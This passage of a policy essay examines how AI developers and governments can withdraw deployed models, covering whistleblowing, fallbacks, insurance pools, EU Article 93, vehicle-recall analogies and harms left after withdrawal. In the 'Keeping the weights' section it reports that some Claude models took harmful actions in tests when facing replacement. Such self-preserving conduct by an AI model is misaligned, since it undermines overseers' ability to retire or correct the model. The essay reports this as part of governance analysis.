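Simester and Zhang's model implies that paying managers to report bad news works only if someone else can check the news. AI developers have so far put more emphasis on protecting people who report problems than on paying them. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate reports, protect staff who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter.

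This channel covers breaches of the policy, but the policy has no rule about withdrawing deployed models. An employee who thinks a model should be withdrawn may therefore have no breach to report. Fewer employees can also now see all the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted version, because some of the information is very sensitive.

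US vehicle law also offers whistleblowers money. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer whose information had helped it penalize Hyundai and Kia over late recalls. Because the award was a share of the penalties, NHTSA paid it only after checking the claim, and an invented fault would have earned nothing. However, the engineer had come forward five years earlier, in 2016, and if an AI developer's employee had to wait that long, the model in question would no longer be in use.

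### Rehearsals and fallback models

Withdrawal can be delayed for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests. Staff may not know who is in charge, or may find that other products break when they restore an older model. Rehearsal deals with both problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training operators on the most likely and most damaging scenarios, and on faults that nobody has identified yet. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a promise to run exercises for emergencies such as restricting access to a deployed model, but version 3.4 does not contain that promise.

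OpenAI can stop its research workloads for models under development within 35 seconds of an order, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure does not cover public models. When a company withdraws a public model, finding an alternative for its users takes longer than switching off the servers, which Anthropic did in less than five hours once it had an order.

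After the June suspension, the research firm Forrester advised companies to set up a way to route work to other suppliers and to test replacement models before they need them. Forrester's *Total Recall* also recommends listing every workflow that requests a specific model by name and asking software vendors which models their products use. Otherwise, a company may not learn that it depends on a model until a vendor's product fails. This preparation costs money because models behave differently, and a workflow designed for one may need redesigning for another.

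Fallbacks matter most for users who could come to serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance to fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human operators. But an older model may have the same fault. In the scenario with the hijacked requests, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked them all. For some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, limiting the role of AI may be safer than relying on any fallback.

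These precautions would have done little for people attached to GPT-4o, because they saw no other model as a replacement. A slower withdrawal with support might harm them less than a sudden one, provided the fault is not urgent.

### Contracts and pooled insurance

A developer can reserve the right to withdraw a model in its contracts. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to work out before launch what they would owe in refunds, so that the cost doesn't become an obstacle later. Subscribers might get credit for lost time, for example, and businesses might get money for losses. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy and could catch a deal that promises too much availability.

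A contract that lets the developer withdraw a model for any reason gives the customer less assurance of service, so the customer will presumably want a lower price. A clause that allows withdrawal only for safety reasons, with an outside body to settle disputes, would reassure customers more but give the developer less freedom to act on a suspicion.

Contracts don't protect a developer from losing customers to a rival. Developers could insure one another against that loss through a common pool. This arrangement is hypothetical, but the earlier example of two developers with the same fault shows how it might work and how it could fail.

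Suppose the pool pays $21 million to a developer that withdraws alone. Its earnings rise from $60 million to $81 million, slightly more than the $80 million it would earn if both models stayed up, so one developer now has a reason to withdraw. But the other would still earn more by staying ($110 million) than by withdrawing too ($90 million).

If the pool collects the $21 million from the rival that gained the customers, the rival earns $89 million, less than the $90 million it would earn by withdrawing too. Each developer then earns more by withdrawing, whatever the other does, so both withdraw and the pool collects and pays out nothing.

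The scheme would need an assessor to confirm that both models have the fault, because otherwise it would fine a company for selling a sound model. Payments between competitors could also raise antitrust problems. And a pool financed by ordinary premiums might make developers less careful before launch, as insurance often does.

### Keeping the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that, in tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company hoped that models would have less reason to resist retirement if it were less final.

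Preservation may reduce human resistance in a similar way. A manager who doubts that a fault is real can more easily accept a withdrawal if the model could be back next week. However, preservation also makes it easier to restore a model too soon, as when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of removing it. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with outside testers involved.

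Storing a withdrawn model's weights is cheap, but the weights of a dangerous model remain worth stealing. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately. That promise is hard to reconcile with a commitment to keep every model's weights, and the current policy does not include it. For the most dangerous models, a developer may have to choose between keeping the weights so that the withdrawal is easy to reverse and deleting them to make it permanent.

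### What governments can order

A legal power to order withdrawal bypasses internal resistance almost entirely, since staff have little reason to lobby an executive who has no choice. The most explicit such power is Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can accept binding commitments to reduce the model's risks.

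The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only four months ago, on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the latest deadline applies to the models with the longest-established users.

A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €900 million. If its flagship model brought in €3 billion a year, that fine would equal less than four months of the model's revenue. A company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to withdraw the model, although defying a regulator has other consequences.

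The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits companies to more before the Commission gets involved. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are unacceptable. They define their own criteria for acceptable risk, which brings back the problem of self-written rules, but they have to do so in advance and show the Commission. The code also calls for giving staff who assess risks enough independence. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit this code and California's law on frontier AI.

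American arrangements are looser. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require each company to name someone who can withdraw a deployed model. This would take little effort and fill the gap in the developers' own frameworks.

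In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed going further, with mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Blocking training would keep a dangerous model from acquiring users, but it wouldn't help with a fault that appears after six months of use. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

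#### The risk of political misuse

A government that can order withdrawals can also use that power to punish a company or favor its rivals. The June 2026 directive, issued under export law on evidence that Anthropic had heard only verbally, shows how little formal process a government may follow when it improvises such a power. Forrester concluded that customers now have to treat national security policy as a risk to their supply of models.

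A government without the power to order a recall could still misuse other laws to force a model's withdrawal. A dedicated recall law could require written evidence, a technical evaluation and quick court review. In an emergency the government could order the recall first, but the order would lapse after a few days unless the government produced its evidence. These requirements would slow some justified withdrawals, and a government might still hide weak evidence by calling it a national secret.

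### How vehicle recalls work

US vehicle safety law has dealt with these problems since 1966. A manufacturer that determines its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. If it refuses, the agency can investigate, hold a public meeting and order a recall, which the company can contest in court. Formal orders are very rare, because companies nearly always agree to a recall before the agency issues one.

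The agency's figures for 2014 show how much recalling happens under pressure.

| Vehicle recalls in 2014 | Recalls | Vehicles | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenced by NHTSA's investigations or enforcement | 123 | 19.1 million | 155,000 |
| Started by manufacturers without that influence | 680 | 44.8 million | 66,000 |
| Total | 803 | 63.9 million | 80,000 |

Manufacturers started about 85 percent of recalls on their own, but the recalls that followed government pressure were more than twice as large on average. This may be because companies resist more when a recall is expensive, or because the agency concentrates on defects affecting many cars. The year was also unusual because of General Motors' ignition switches, and companies make "voluntary" recalls partly because they know the agency could step in.

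An AI law could easily repeat a weakness in the reporting rule that applied to GM. Manufacturers must report a safety defect once they determine that one exists, but GM's engineers had classified the switch problem as a matter of customer convenience. GM paid a $35 million penalty for reporting late, a small sum for a company of its size. The rule gives companies a reason not to recognize defects, so since 2000 US law has also required manufacturers to send the agency regular data on deaths, injuries and complaints, whatever they believe caused them. AI developers could report serious harms in the same way.

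A car recall also disrupts users less than most AI withdrawals do. The owner usually keeps the car and gets it repaired, so the closest AI equivalent is a filter or a corrected version of the model. But owners have to bring the car in, and NHTSA has estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles go unrepaired, whereas a developer can change a model on its own servers for everyone at once. Vehicle law is therefore a better guide to making companies admit faults than to handling users who lose a service.

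### What remains after a model is gone

Switching off a model does not undo the decisions people made with it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, sorts what remains into six kinds:

- Legitimacy debris is lost trust in the institution, even among people the system never affected.
- Accountability debris is harm that nobody has responsibility for putting right.
- Capability debris is the loss of skills that staff stopped using.
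- Data debris consists of records that still contain the system's classifications.
- Procedural debris is a workflow that still assumes the system's outputs.
- Equity debris is lasting harm to particular people, such as a benefit wrongly refused.

In the best-documented case, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases linked to the financial damage. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, over a year after the system had stopped. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

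Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's," left much less evidence. Amazon abandoned the project, but nobody outside the company knows whether three years of its scores changed how recruiters judge applicants. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect is an inference.

Frimpong proposes a protocol that starts with written criteria for withdrawal. The organization then preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, checks its records for contamination, gives people a way to contest past decisions and names an official responsible for the remaining risk. For a general-purpose model, customers would have to do much of this work, because the developer often doesn't know which decisions they based on the model's answers. The developer could still tell them which dates and kinds of output were affected.

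Nobody has tested the protocol. Frimpong argues that the main obstacle to adopting it is that companies that document their failures candidly create evidence for the people suing them, while competitors that stay silent do not. He therefore expects companies to adopt it only if regulators or large buyers require it, and if the law gives some protection to those who report in good faith, as it does in aviation.

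The protocol might even increase internal resistance. A product manager who knows that withdrawal leads to a formal inquiry with named officials has one more reason to argue for a filter instead. Developers could reduce that problem by requiring only a short justification from the person who stops the model and having someone else lead the inquiry afterward. If serious faults led to the same inquiry whether or not the company withdrew the model, keeping it in use would no longer avoid one.
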